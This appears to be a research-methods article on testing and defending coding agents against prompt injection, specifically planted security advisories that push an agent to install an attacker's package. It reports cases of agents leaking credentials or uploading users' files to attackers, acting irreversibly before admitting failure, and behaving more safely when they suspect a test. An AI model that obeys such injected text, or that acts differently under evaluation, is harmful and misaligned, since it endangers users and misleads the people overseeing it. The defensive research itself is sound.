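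Two further checks make the results easier to interpret. The first is to run the task without the demand on the page, to see how often the agent changes libraries anyway. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of injection tests for command-line agents, runs every task with and without the attack for this reason. The second is to have the user ask for the new package directly. If the agent can't install it even then, its failure to install it after reading the page isn't evidence of caution. *AgentDojo* includes a check of this kind, which gives the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary request, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

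### What has to match

In a matched pair, everything except the cue under test should be the same. The table lists the features most likely to cause trouble.

| Feature | How to match it | Mistake this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Give the same flaw, affected versions and history of attacks | Crediting the tone when the agent had an extra reason to act |
| Stated severity | Use the same score and description of the damage | Confusing greater danger with urgency |
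| Request | Name the same package and installation steps | Confusing an easier request with a more persuasive one |
| Length | Replace a missing cue with an equally long, neutral sentence | Crediting the cue for the effect of extra text |
| Imperative wording | Use "should" in every version, or "must" in every version | Confusing a command with urgency or authority |
| Format | Use the same headings, capitals and banner, and change only the banner's words | Crediting the words for the effect of the layout |
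| Position | Put the request in the same place, and vary where the cue appears | Crediting the cue for the effect of order |
| Source address | Use the same unfamiliar address, page title and search summary | Confusing evidence about the publisher with official wording |

Burnat and Davidson (2026) applied such rules strictly in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, which tested whether open models responded differently when a request was described as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user or as a standalone request. Only the clause giving that description changed, while the surrounding text, the speaker and the type of message stayed the same. They also wrote two versions of each request and had a language model rate whether both asked for the same thing, with the changing clause hidden. All 20 pairs scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

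Deadlines are harder to match across versions because they are also claims about the world. In the attack where the website helped first, the deadline both applied pressure and ruled out a safe alternative. A test could put the relevant date in every version to address this. For example, all four pages could state that attacks on the library began on Monday, and only the urgent pages would tell the reader to hurry because of them.

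Because the address stays the same, the test of authority measures only what official wording does on a website that gives the agent no other reason to trust it.

### Checking that the cue got through

If urgency seems to make no difference, the agent may not have received the urgent text. Some browsing tools drop banners or truncate long pages, so the tester should save the exact text that entered the agent's context.

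The wording may fail to convey what the tester intended. People who don't know the purpose of the study can check this by rating each page for urgency, official tone, severity and plausibility. The urgent pages should score higher on urgency and about the same on everything else. If readers also think the flaw is more severe, the pages no longer differ only in urgency.

The tester can ask the model who issued the notice and how soon readers are told to act. This should happen in a separate conversation, because asking during the task would draw the model's attention to those details. A correct answer shows that the model can identify the issuer and the deadline, but not that either affected its decision.

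Each combination also needs several paraphrases, because one sentence might work unusually well or badly for reasons unrelated to the cue. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, for example, three wordings of the same timing phrase had success rates with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. Suppose the paraphrases in each version vary this much, and the tester writes $k$ of them for each. Even with unlimited runs, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of

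$$14\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}.$$

That is about 20 points with one paraphrase, 11 with three and 6 with ten. More pages can reduce it, but more runs of the same pages can't. Writing each base page once and producing all four versions from it also helps, because the base page's quirks cancel out and only the wording of the cue varies. Boots lists paraphrases, matched lengths and varied placement as controls that tests of appeals from another agent still need.

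### Recording what the agent did

A single success rate hides important differences between responses. An agent that checks the database and rejects the page has done something quite different from one that didn't notice the warning. The tester can classify each run by the first of these responses to occur after the agent reads the page:

| Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Acts | Installs the package without consulting another source |
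| Verifies first | Consults the database, the registry or the library's own website |
| Asks the user | Stops and asks before making the change |
| Warns | Keeps the old library and tells the user about the claim |
| Ignores | Keeps the old library and does not mention the claim |

The tester should record whether the agent checked first and whether it installed the package as separate results, because an agent may check and still make the wrong choice. Urgency could affect the checking more than the final decision. If it cut the share of runs with a check from 70% to 40% without changing the number of installations, the attack success rate would not show the change.

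A log of the agent's commands is the best evidence of an installation. The agent's final message can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found agents that took irreversible actions and only afterwards said they couldn't do the task. In one example, an agent cancelled a flight before discovering that it couldn't book another. An agent that installs the package and then warns the user has still acted. Merely quoting the page is not a failure, and *INFUSE* doesn't count it as one.

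Wang and colleagues note that WASP, an earlier set of tests for web agents, distinguishes partial progress towards the attacker's goal from completing it. If the agent starts the installation but a permission prompt stops it, the tester should record both the attempt and the block, because the wording may have persuaded the agent even though the computer stayed safe.

A human or a language model usually has to judge whether a message warns the user or asks a question. The judge should not know which version the agent read. In Burnat and Davidson's study, the first judge model saw the request and the response but not the clause that described the setting. When they scored all 5,040 responses again with a second judge model, most of the differences between model families were no longer statistically significant. One judge measured whether the model had helped with a harmful task, and the other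 measured whether its response contained unsafe material.

The agent might also never open the page. Rashidi separated these runs from those in which the agent read the instruction and resisted it. When the instruction was in the first tool's output, GPT-4o mini followed it in 12 trials, resisted it in 6 and never reached it in 2. When it was in the second tool's output, the model followed it in 4 trials, resisted it in 3 and never reached it in 13. Once the agent reached the instruction, it followed it 67% of the time in the first position and 57% in the second, so the drop from 12 successes to 4 is weak evidence of greater resistance.

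In the date-library test, runs that never reached the page can safely be left out only if the cue couldn't have affected whether the agent opened the page. If the search results showed the word "urgent", for instance, the agents that opened the urgent page might differ from those that opened the neutral one. The two pages therefore need the same title and search summary.

### Less cautious, or worse at telling true from false?

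If urgency doubles the share of false advisories that an agent acts on, the agent may have become readier to act on any advisory, or worse at telling genuine ones from false ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities.

The theory treats each decision as a comparison between the strength of the evidence and a threshold. Let $H$ be the share of genuine advisories that the agent acts on, $F$ the share of false ones, and $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The agent's sensitivity $d'$ and its threshold $c$ are then

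$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

Higher sensitivity means the agent is better at telling genuine advisories from false ones. With a higher threshold, it needs stronger evidence before acting. These formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with the same variance for genuine and false advisories.

The table gives one invented result for neutral wording and two for urgent wording.

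| Result | Acts on genuine | Acts on false | Sensitivity $d'$ | Threshold $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| Urgent wording, less cautious agent | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Urgent wording, poorer judgement | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

For neutral wording, $z(0.6)$ is 0.25 and $z(0.2)$ is −0.84. Their difference is about 1.1, and their sum multiplied by −1/2 is 0.29.

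The attack success rate doubles from 20% to 40% in both urgent cases. In the first, the agent also acts on more genuine advisories, so only its threshold has moved. In the second, it acts on no more genuine advisories than before, so it has become much worse at telling them from false ones. The threshold falls in this case too, but the loss of sensitivity is the larger problem.

Becoming less cautious can still cost more than it saves. Suppose 20 of every 100 advisories are false, as in the earlier calculation about deadlines. Obeying a false one costs $10,000, and failing to act on a genuine one costs $500. With the lower threshold, the agent acts on 16 more genuine advisories, saving $8,000, and on 4 more false ones, losing $40,000.

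Some recent evidence suggests that wording affects a model's threshold for refusing more than its sensitivity to whether a request is safe. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system messages with eight different purposes. After accounting for other factors, the message's purpose explained 28.6% of the remaining variation in thresholds but only 8.0% of the remaining variation in sensitivity. Every model refused more readily when the message emphasized refusing than when it emphasized answering. But system messages have real authority, so text on a web page might have a different effect.

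Threshold and sensitivity don't separate perfectly. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. The threshold for calling a text AI-written moved reliably in all 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to change in both conditions. Sensitivity, the ability to tell AI texts from others, moved reliably in 3 of those 14. In 24 of all 72 comparisons, the threshold didn't move at all because the model gave nearly every text the same answer.

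A threshold can also reflect a habit unrelated to the evidence. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether using a tool, such as a humidifier, was wise in a given situation, such as a dry room, and then reversed the question by asking whether using it was a mistake. In 4 of 16 models, the apparent reluctance to use tools came mostly from a preference for the word "no".

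In a reversed version of the date-library test, the user would ask for an upgrade and the page would tell readers to postpone it, so obeying the page would mean doing nothing. If urgency increased installations in the original test but didn't make agents postpone the upgrade in the reversed one, it would have made them more active rather than more obedient.

### Putting the results into one model

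A regression can estimate the effects of both cues and truth together. Let $U$, $A$ and $T$ equal 1 when the page is urgent, when it claims authority and when it is genuine, and 0 otherwise. For scenario $i$ and paraphrase $j$, the probability $P$ that the agent installs the package follows

$$\begin{aligned}\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = {} & \beta_0 + \beta_U U + \beta_A A + \beta_{UA}\,UA + \beta_T T \\ & + \beta_{UT}\,UT + \beta_{AT}\,AT + \beta_{UAT}\,UAT + s_i + r_j.\end{aligned}$$

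The left-hand side is the log odds. The terms $s_i$ and $r_j$ are random effects, which allow some scenarios and paraphrases to produce more installations than others. The date library is one scenario, and others might involve a payment tool or an email server. The model should also let each cue's effect vary between scenarios, so that one very susceptible scenario isn't mistaken for a general result.

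$\beta_U$ measures how urgency changes the odds that an agent acts on a false page that claims no authority. In the invented results above, the rate for false pages rises from 20% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so $\beta_U$ is 0.98. $\beta_{UT}$ measures how much this effect differs for genuine pages. It is zero for the agent that became less cautious, because its odds of acting on genuine pages are also multiplied by 2.7. It is −0.98 for the agent with poorer judgement, because urgency didn't change how often that agent acted on genuine pages.

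The interaction term $\beta_{UA}$ measures whether one cue changes the effect of the other on false pages. The tester should decide in advance whether to measure this in odds or in percentage points. Suppose that false pages succeed 5% of the time with neutral wording, and that each cue doubles the odds. Each cue alone then raises the rate to 9.5%, and both together raise it to 17.4%. The cues don't interact in odds, but they do in percentage points, because adding their separate gains to the 5% baseline would give only 14%.

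To test the security pretext, the tester would add a term to the regression for the reason the page gives and let it interact with the cues. The tester should also report each agent separately, since urgency might make one agent obedient and another suspicious. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) used a similar regression to study moral judgements and found almost no average effect of the language in which a story was written, because some models became more lenient and others harsher.

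Random effects also need enough data. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models in 54 languages, left out one interaction because it had only one observation for each combination, which was too few to distinguish the interaction from noise. Burnat and Davidson had only 20 items, so they used a simpler regression and adjusted its standard errors for repeated answers to the same item. They planned to add random effects once they had 480 items.

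### How many runs?

Suppose two versions have expected success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, which differ by $\delta$. The result of a single run has a variance of $v_1 = p_1(1-p_1)$ for the first version and $v_2 = p_2(1-p_2)$ for the second. The number of independent runs needed for each version is then approximately

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The last column of the table covers the case where the tester runs each page ten times and results for the same page have a correlation of 0.1.

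| Neutral version | Version with cue | Independent runs per version | Runs per version with repeated pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 28 | 53 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 820 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 4,700 | 8,900 |

Rashidi calculated the first figure after finding that 20 trials were too few. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) obtained 4,670 for the comparison between 0.5% and 1%.

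Repeated runs of the same page add less information than runs of new pages. Kaur uses the standard correction, which multiplies the required number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of runs per page and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With 25 runs per page and a correlation of 0.1, the test would need 3.4 times as many runs. Matched pairs recover some of the lost information, because a scenario that is unusually easy for the attacker is easy in both versions.

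Detecting an interaction between urgency and authority takes many more runs than detecting the effect of one cue. Suppose the success rate is 5% for the neutral page, 10% with either cue alone and 20% with both. Urgency then adds 5 points without authority and 10 points with it. Detecting the 5-point difference between those two effects would take about 1,200 independent runs of each of the four pages, or almost 4,900 runs on false advisories alone.

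For a complicated design, simulation is a more reliable way to choose a sample size than a formula. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, a 2026 study of deception, the researchers fitted their regression to pilot data, used it to generate 1,000 artificial data sets for each sample size, and counted how often the analysis detected the interaction. Because small pilots can exaggerate an effect, they repeated the simulation with effects three-quarters and half as large. Questions within one study can also need very different sample sizes. From their pilot, Burnat and Davidson estimated that one comparison of refusal rates would need 103 items and another would need 884.

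Testing many cues and models also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons and none of the effects is real, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. Holm's method corrects for this by ordering the p-values and requiring the smallest to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison the user runs, including those the user might prefer not to report. The tester should still choose the main comparisons before seeing any results.

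A larger sample helps little if the agent almost never acts or almost always does. Kaur calculates that zero failures in 520 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.57%. If both versions gave that result, urgency could still have doubled the rate from 0.2% to 0.4%. Signal detection has the same problem, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. Researchers usually add half a success and one trial to each count, but the result then depends on the number of runs. Zero in 200 gives a $z$ of −2.8, while zero in 1,000 gives −3.3, so sensitivity appears to rise by 0.5 even though the agent's behavior is the same.

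A tester can run a pilot to find scenarios in which the agent sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't, as the 2026 persuasion study did with its six substances. Such scenarios exaggerate how often the cue would matter, so the tester should also report results for an unselected set. It also helps to include an older agent known to fall for such pages. If the cue has no effect on that agent either, the test may be too weak to detect one.

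### Agents that suspect a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully than it would in real use. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found signs of such suspicion in 19% of dangerous single-step tasks and 6% of longer ones, counting only those with visible reasoning. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the tasks where it showed signs of suspicion and 39% of the others. This correlation doesn't establish that suspicion made the model safer, because the danger may also have been easiest to see in the tasks that looked most like tests.

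If agents were equally likely to suspect a test on every page, their suspicion would mostly lower all the installation rates and make effects harder to detect. Suspicion is a bigger problem when the cue itself causes it. Suppose that urgency raises the installation rate from 20% to 30% among agents that don't suspect a test, and that suspicious agents never install anything. If 10% of agents are suspicious on the neutral page and 40% on the urgent one, the overall installation rate is 18% on both. The tester would conclude that urgency has no effect, even though urgency would be dangerous in real use.

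Searching an agent's reasoning for remarks about tests is not enough to rule out that it noticed the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts gave no sign that it had noticed. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code differently in tests. When they removed every detected remark about testing from one model's reasoning, a 7-point difference in behaviour remained.

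Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Heidari and colleagues describe one study in which remarks about being tested had little effect on open reasoning models, and another in which such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognizing a test, mentioning it and acting on it.

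Making the task believable should help. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' suspicion depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the setting was. A real project with a real broken build is therefore a better starting point than a detailed imitation of a company without a plausible task. The UK AI Security Institute checks its simulations by testing whether models can tell them from real use, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). For the date library, the tester could run this check separately on each of the four pages to see whether the urgent or official ones look more like tests.

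### Attackers who keep trying

The test so far uses fixed pages, but real attackers can change a page that doesn't work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and none withstood strong attacks designed to get around it. In one comparison, human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attack succeeded in none.

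Automated attackers also find weaknesses that fixed attacks miss. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new injections for *AgentDojo* tasks. Against the DRIFT defence, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 3.9% for the fixed attack and 9.0% for the generated ones. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time on a small Qwen3 model with defences that had stopped most fixed attacks.

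The matched pages can still show whether urgency affects the agent, but not how much safer the agent would be if urgency stopped working, because attackers might find other wording that works just as well. To measure this, a tester could randomly divide attackers into two groups with the same goal, time and number of attempts. One group would be allowed any wording, and the other would be barred from using deadlines or claiming that a message comes from an official source. If both groups succeeded equally often, removing those cues would have made little difference to the danger. Random assignment would also avoid a problem in the public competition, where participants chose when to use each cue.

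In this experiment, an attacker's attempts aren't separate trials, because each builds on what the attacker learned from the last. Kaur argues that a whole campaign is one trial, even if it contains a hundred attempts. Detecting a difference between 25% and 60% would therefore take about 28 independent campaigns in each group, with new attackers or a fresh start each time.

When an attack campaign fails, the tester should also confirm that the same attacker can beat an agent with a known weakness before drawing conclusions. *RAISED* (2026), which describes a method for training agents to resist injections, reports that an automated attacker used against its model never received enough feedback to improve its attempts. The paper does not count this failure as evidence that the model was safe.

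## How can an agent resist false warnings and still act on real ones?

Coding agents already help fix real security flaws, so developers can't simply train them to ignore security warnings. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, searched the code changes cited in GitHub's reviewed advisories for signs of coding agents, such as a note naming Claude or Copilot as co-author. They found such signs for 469 advisories, 249 of them about flaws rated high or critical. The share with such signs rose from 1.0% in 2025 to 4.1% in the first nine months of 2026. The notes don't show how much of a fix the agent wrote, and anyone can add or delete them.

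Agents also choose library versions that deserve a warning. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) reports that when models named library versions in their code, they chose a version with a known security flaw in between a third and just over half of the tasks. Most of these versions had flaws rated high or critical. In tests for *YUL* (2026), a tool that stops agents from adding outdated libraries, agents chose an outdated version in 29% of runs with Claude Opus and 39% with DeepSeek.

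### Training models to rank sources

Training on the instruction hierarchy is meant to stop a text from gaining authority just by claiming it. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5 Mini on exercises that each began with a simple rule from a high-ranking source, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model wrote lower-ranking messages to try to make GPT-5 Mini break the rule, and revised them whenever they failed. GPT-5 Mini earned a reward only if a program confirmed that it had kept the rule.

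The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model, and these attackers revised their attempts as they went. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked each answer, the attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

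Some training exercises used harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model failed if it refused them. When Guo and colleagues left these out, the average score on tests for needless refusals fell from 95% to 83%. A developer could similarly train a model on a mix of urgent, genuine security advisories and calm, false ones. The model would then learn not to treat pressure as a reason to act or to refuse.

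The published exercises don't test this, because they use simple rules about passwords, formats and forbidden words. Even a model that ranks its sources perfectly can be misled by a false claim, such as the one about the date library.

### Labels and filters

Two easier defences are to label which text the model should trust and to repeat the user's request after the retrieved text. The urgent wording stays in the context, but the model gets a reminder of whose task it is doing. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated attacker that kept revising its text succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

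Filters are meant to keep malicious text from reaching the agent. The same researchers tested four, and their automated attacker beat three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Some of the successful texts were calm and official, presenting the harmful action as company policy or as a routine check to complete before the user's task. A filter for urgent language would probably have missed them. Real companies also have policies and routine checks, so it is hard to block such texts without also blocking legitimate ones.

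Filters can disrupt harmless work even when they miss attacks. In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a text classifier on three models and found that it interfered with 61% to 65% of harmless tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### Checking the action

Other defences examine what the agent is about to do. SIEVE, built by Liang and colleagues, first has a model turn the user's request into a plan that lists the expected steps and where the values for each step should come from. For example, if the user asks for a $50 transfer, the plan fixes the amount at $50.

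A program then compares each proposed action with the plan and lets exact matches through. It sends every other action to a language model, which scores the action mainly on whether it is necessary for the user's task. SIEVE approves the action, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the score.

Urgent wording can't influence the program's comparison, but it might influence the language model, whose input includes what the agent has read. In the failing build, replacing the library would not be in the plan, so the decision would go to the model. If the page convinced the model that the library was causing the failure, the model might approve the replacement.

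AgentSentry tests whether retrieved text caused an agent's proposed action. Before the agent acts, the system repeats the decision with the commands removed from the text but the useful facts left in. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the commands probably caused it. The system also repeats the decision with a standard prompt in place of the user's request, which can expose a planted goal before the agent acts on it. When the system finds an attack, it blocks the action and lets the agent continue from the cleaned text.

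The table compares these systems with the text classifier and with IPIGuard, which restricts the agent to a sequence of tools planned in advance. Each cell gives the rate without the defence, then with it.

| Defence | Test and model | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 9.8% | 78.4% → 41.2% |
| AgentSentry | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 26.2% → 0% | 78.4% → 76.3% |
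| SIEVE | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% → 0.3% | 89.7% → 87.6% |
| IPIGuard | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 2.8% | 100% → 42.5% |
| SIEVE | AgentLure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.1% → 5.9% | 100% → 97.5% |

IPIGuard had the lowest attack success rate on AgentLure, but it stopped the agent from completing more than half of the harmless tasks. In those tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads along the way, and a fixed plan can't allow for that. Responding to a genuine security advisory is this kind of task.

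AgentSentry stopped all 949 attacks on each of three models, so such attacks probably succeed less than 0.4% of the time. It interfered with only two to five of 97 harmless tasks, but raised the average time for a harmless task from 17 to 38 seconds. In one set of 560 attacked tasks, the agent completed 92% of the users' requests when AgentSentry let it continue, compared with 55% when the system stopped at the first sign of an attack.

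Both systems have trouble with false information. Zhang and colleagues wrote 36 attacks to get around AgentSentry. Nineteen worked on an undefended agent, and two of those also worked against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. A false claim that the date library has a critical flaw could get through in the same way. Removing commands can also damage genuine advice, such as the update commands in React's advisory.

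In all 19 successful attacks on SIEVE in the AgentLure test, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as an email or a calendar event, and the attacker had completely replaced the genuine instructions. The agent could not have detected the change from anything it had read. Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent needs an "external trust anchor", meaning independent evidence of what is genuine.

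### Checking the warning about the date library

Such evidence often exists for security advisories, but the agent has to find it without following the page's links, which could lead to the attacker's copies.

Suppose the project uses version 4.1 of the date library (the version numbers here are invented). The page gives an identifier for the flaw and lists all versions below 4.3 as affected.

1. **Look up the identifier.** The agent searches GitHub's advisory database and checks that the entry is about this library, since an attacker could copy the identifier of an unrelated flaw. It also searches for the library by name, in case the page gives a wrong identifier for a real flaw.
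2. **Compare the versions.** The agent finds the exact version installed in the project and compares it with the affected versions in the database. Here, the entry confirms that 4.1 is affected and lists 4.3 as the first fixed version.
3. **Confirm the remedy.** The agent goes to the project's official repository through the package registry's entry for the library already in use. The maintainers' release notes confirm that 4.3 fixes the flaw, and they don't mention the new package.
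4. **Act within the permission given.** The programmer asked for a working build. If upgrading to 4.3 repairs it, the upgrade is arguably part of the task. If not, the agent should report the flaw and offer the upgrade. In either case, it should not install the package named on the page.

In this version of the example, the notice describes a real flaw but gives a false remedy. An attacker can easily write such a notice, so confirming the flaw's identifier does not show that the remedy is genuine.

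A digital signature can show who signed a release and that nobody has altered it since. But attackers can sign their own packages, so it helps only if the agent knows whose signature to expect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) adds that checking signatures and pinning package versions reduce the risk from malicious code but don't stop planted instructions, since a trusted GitHub connection can still deliver a malicious README.

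The checks can also end differently:

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The flaw is real, but the installed version is not affected | Keep the library and mention the notice |
| The flaw is real, and the maintainers recommend the new package | Ask before changing libraries |
| Neither the database nor the maintainers mention the flaw | Keep the library and tell the programmer that the claim is unconfirmed |

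A missing database entry is weak evidence that a warning is false, because GitHub has fallen behind with its reviews. Segal and colleagues measured the delay between a project publishing an advisory on GitHub and the reviewed entry appearing in the database. The median delay rose from 0.4 days for entries that appeared in January 2026 to 41.4 days for those that appeared in September. The project's advisory is public during that time, so an agent can find it by also checking the project's repository.

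Asking more models is a poor substitute for these checks. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to look for mistakes, unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test refuted it. False warnings can therefore come from mistakes as well as attacks. The software project curl stopped paying for reports of flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

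Trusted sources can be wrong too. The React versions that the maintainers first recommended would have passed every check above but turned out to have further flaws. Still, checking evidence and permission can make a large difference even for a small model, as it did in Boots's comparison of defences.

### Limiting the damage

Limits on an agent's actions work no matter how persuasive the text is, and they matter because no developer expects to stop every attack. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic reports that on one set of tests, about 0.1% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded, but attackers succeeded 5% to 6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts.

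In its March 2026 statement, OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the company limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI looks for places where untrusted text could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending data to a stranger. If ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, a separate mechanism is designed to show the user the information and ask for confirmation, or block the transmission.

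Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that by default blocks network access and prevents changes outside the project folder. Anthropic illustrates the need for such limits with an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Claude sent the employee's login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Ranking instructions by their source could not have helped, because the malicious prompt came from the user.

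In the failing build, a sandbox with no passwords and no network access would stop the attacker's package from stealing anything during installation. But it would also stop the agent from downloading a genuine fix. The operator could allow connections to the package registry, but the attacker's package may be there too. If the agent adds that package to the project, the package could still steal passwords later, when the programmer runs the project outside the sandbox.

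Permitted connections can be dangerous in other ways. In a case reported to Anthropic, its Cowork agent could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file gave the agent an attacker's access key and instructions to upload the user's files. The agent sent the files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the network filter allowed the upload because the address was approved.

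### Asking the user

A user who has to approve every command may stop reading the requests, just as people stop noticing familiar security warnings. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests were probably harmless. The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%.

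Claude Code also has an "auto mode" that approves some actions without asking. Anthropic says this mode catches about 83% of actions in which the agent goes too far. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that reportedly gets past auto mode most of the time.

If the agent asks the programmer whether it may install an urgent security fix, it passes on the pressure from the page. It would be more useful to say that the maintainers recommend version 4.3 and don't mention the new package, which a stranger uploaded two days ago.

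Users can help by giving agents specific instructions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI advises users to read confirmation requests carefully and to avoid broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed. If a programmer says whether the agent may change libraries, the agent is less likely to rely on a web page to decide.

### The cost of refusing true warnings

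No known study measures how often a defended agent wrongly ignores genuine security advisories. The closest figures come from *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), which tested defences on 40 legitimate and three malicious updates to agents' tools. One defence blocked any update that differed too much from the approved version. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of the legitimate ones (55%), including every update that added a feature. A limit loose enough to allow all 40 legitimate updates blocked only one of the malicious ones.

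The table uses the earlier invented costs to show when such strictness is worthwhile. Of 100 warnings, 20 are false, and obeying a false one costs $10,000. The total cost is given for two cases: when missing a genuine warning costs $500, and when it costs $10,000 because an intruder takes over the server.

| Policy | Total if a missed warning costs $500 | Total if a missed warning costs $10,000 |
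|---|---|---|
| Obey every warning | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Ignore every warning | $40,000 | $800,000 |
| Block all false warnings and 55% of genuine ones | $22,000 | $440,000 |
| Block all false warnings and 5% of genuine ones | $2,000 | $40,000 |

When missing a genuine warning does little harm, even a crude defence is much better than obeying every warning. When missed warnings are very harmful, the defence that blocks 55% of genuine warnings causes more than twice as much harm as having no defence. Raising the agent's threshold for acting is then not enough. The agent has to get better at telling genuine warnings from false ones, which signal detection theory calls sensitivity.

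An agent can avoid some of this harm by reporting a warning it can't confirm, rather than obeying or ignoring it. If it can't confirm the flaw in the date library, it can immediately describe the page's warning to the programmer, list the sources it checked, and carry on repairing the build. If the warning is genuine, the server stays exposed until the programmer reads the message and decides what to do.
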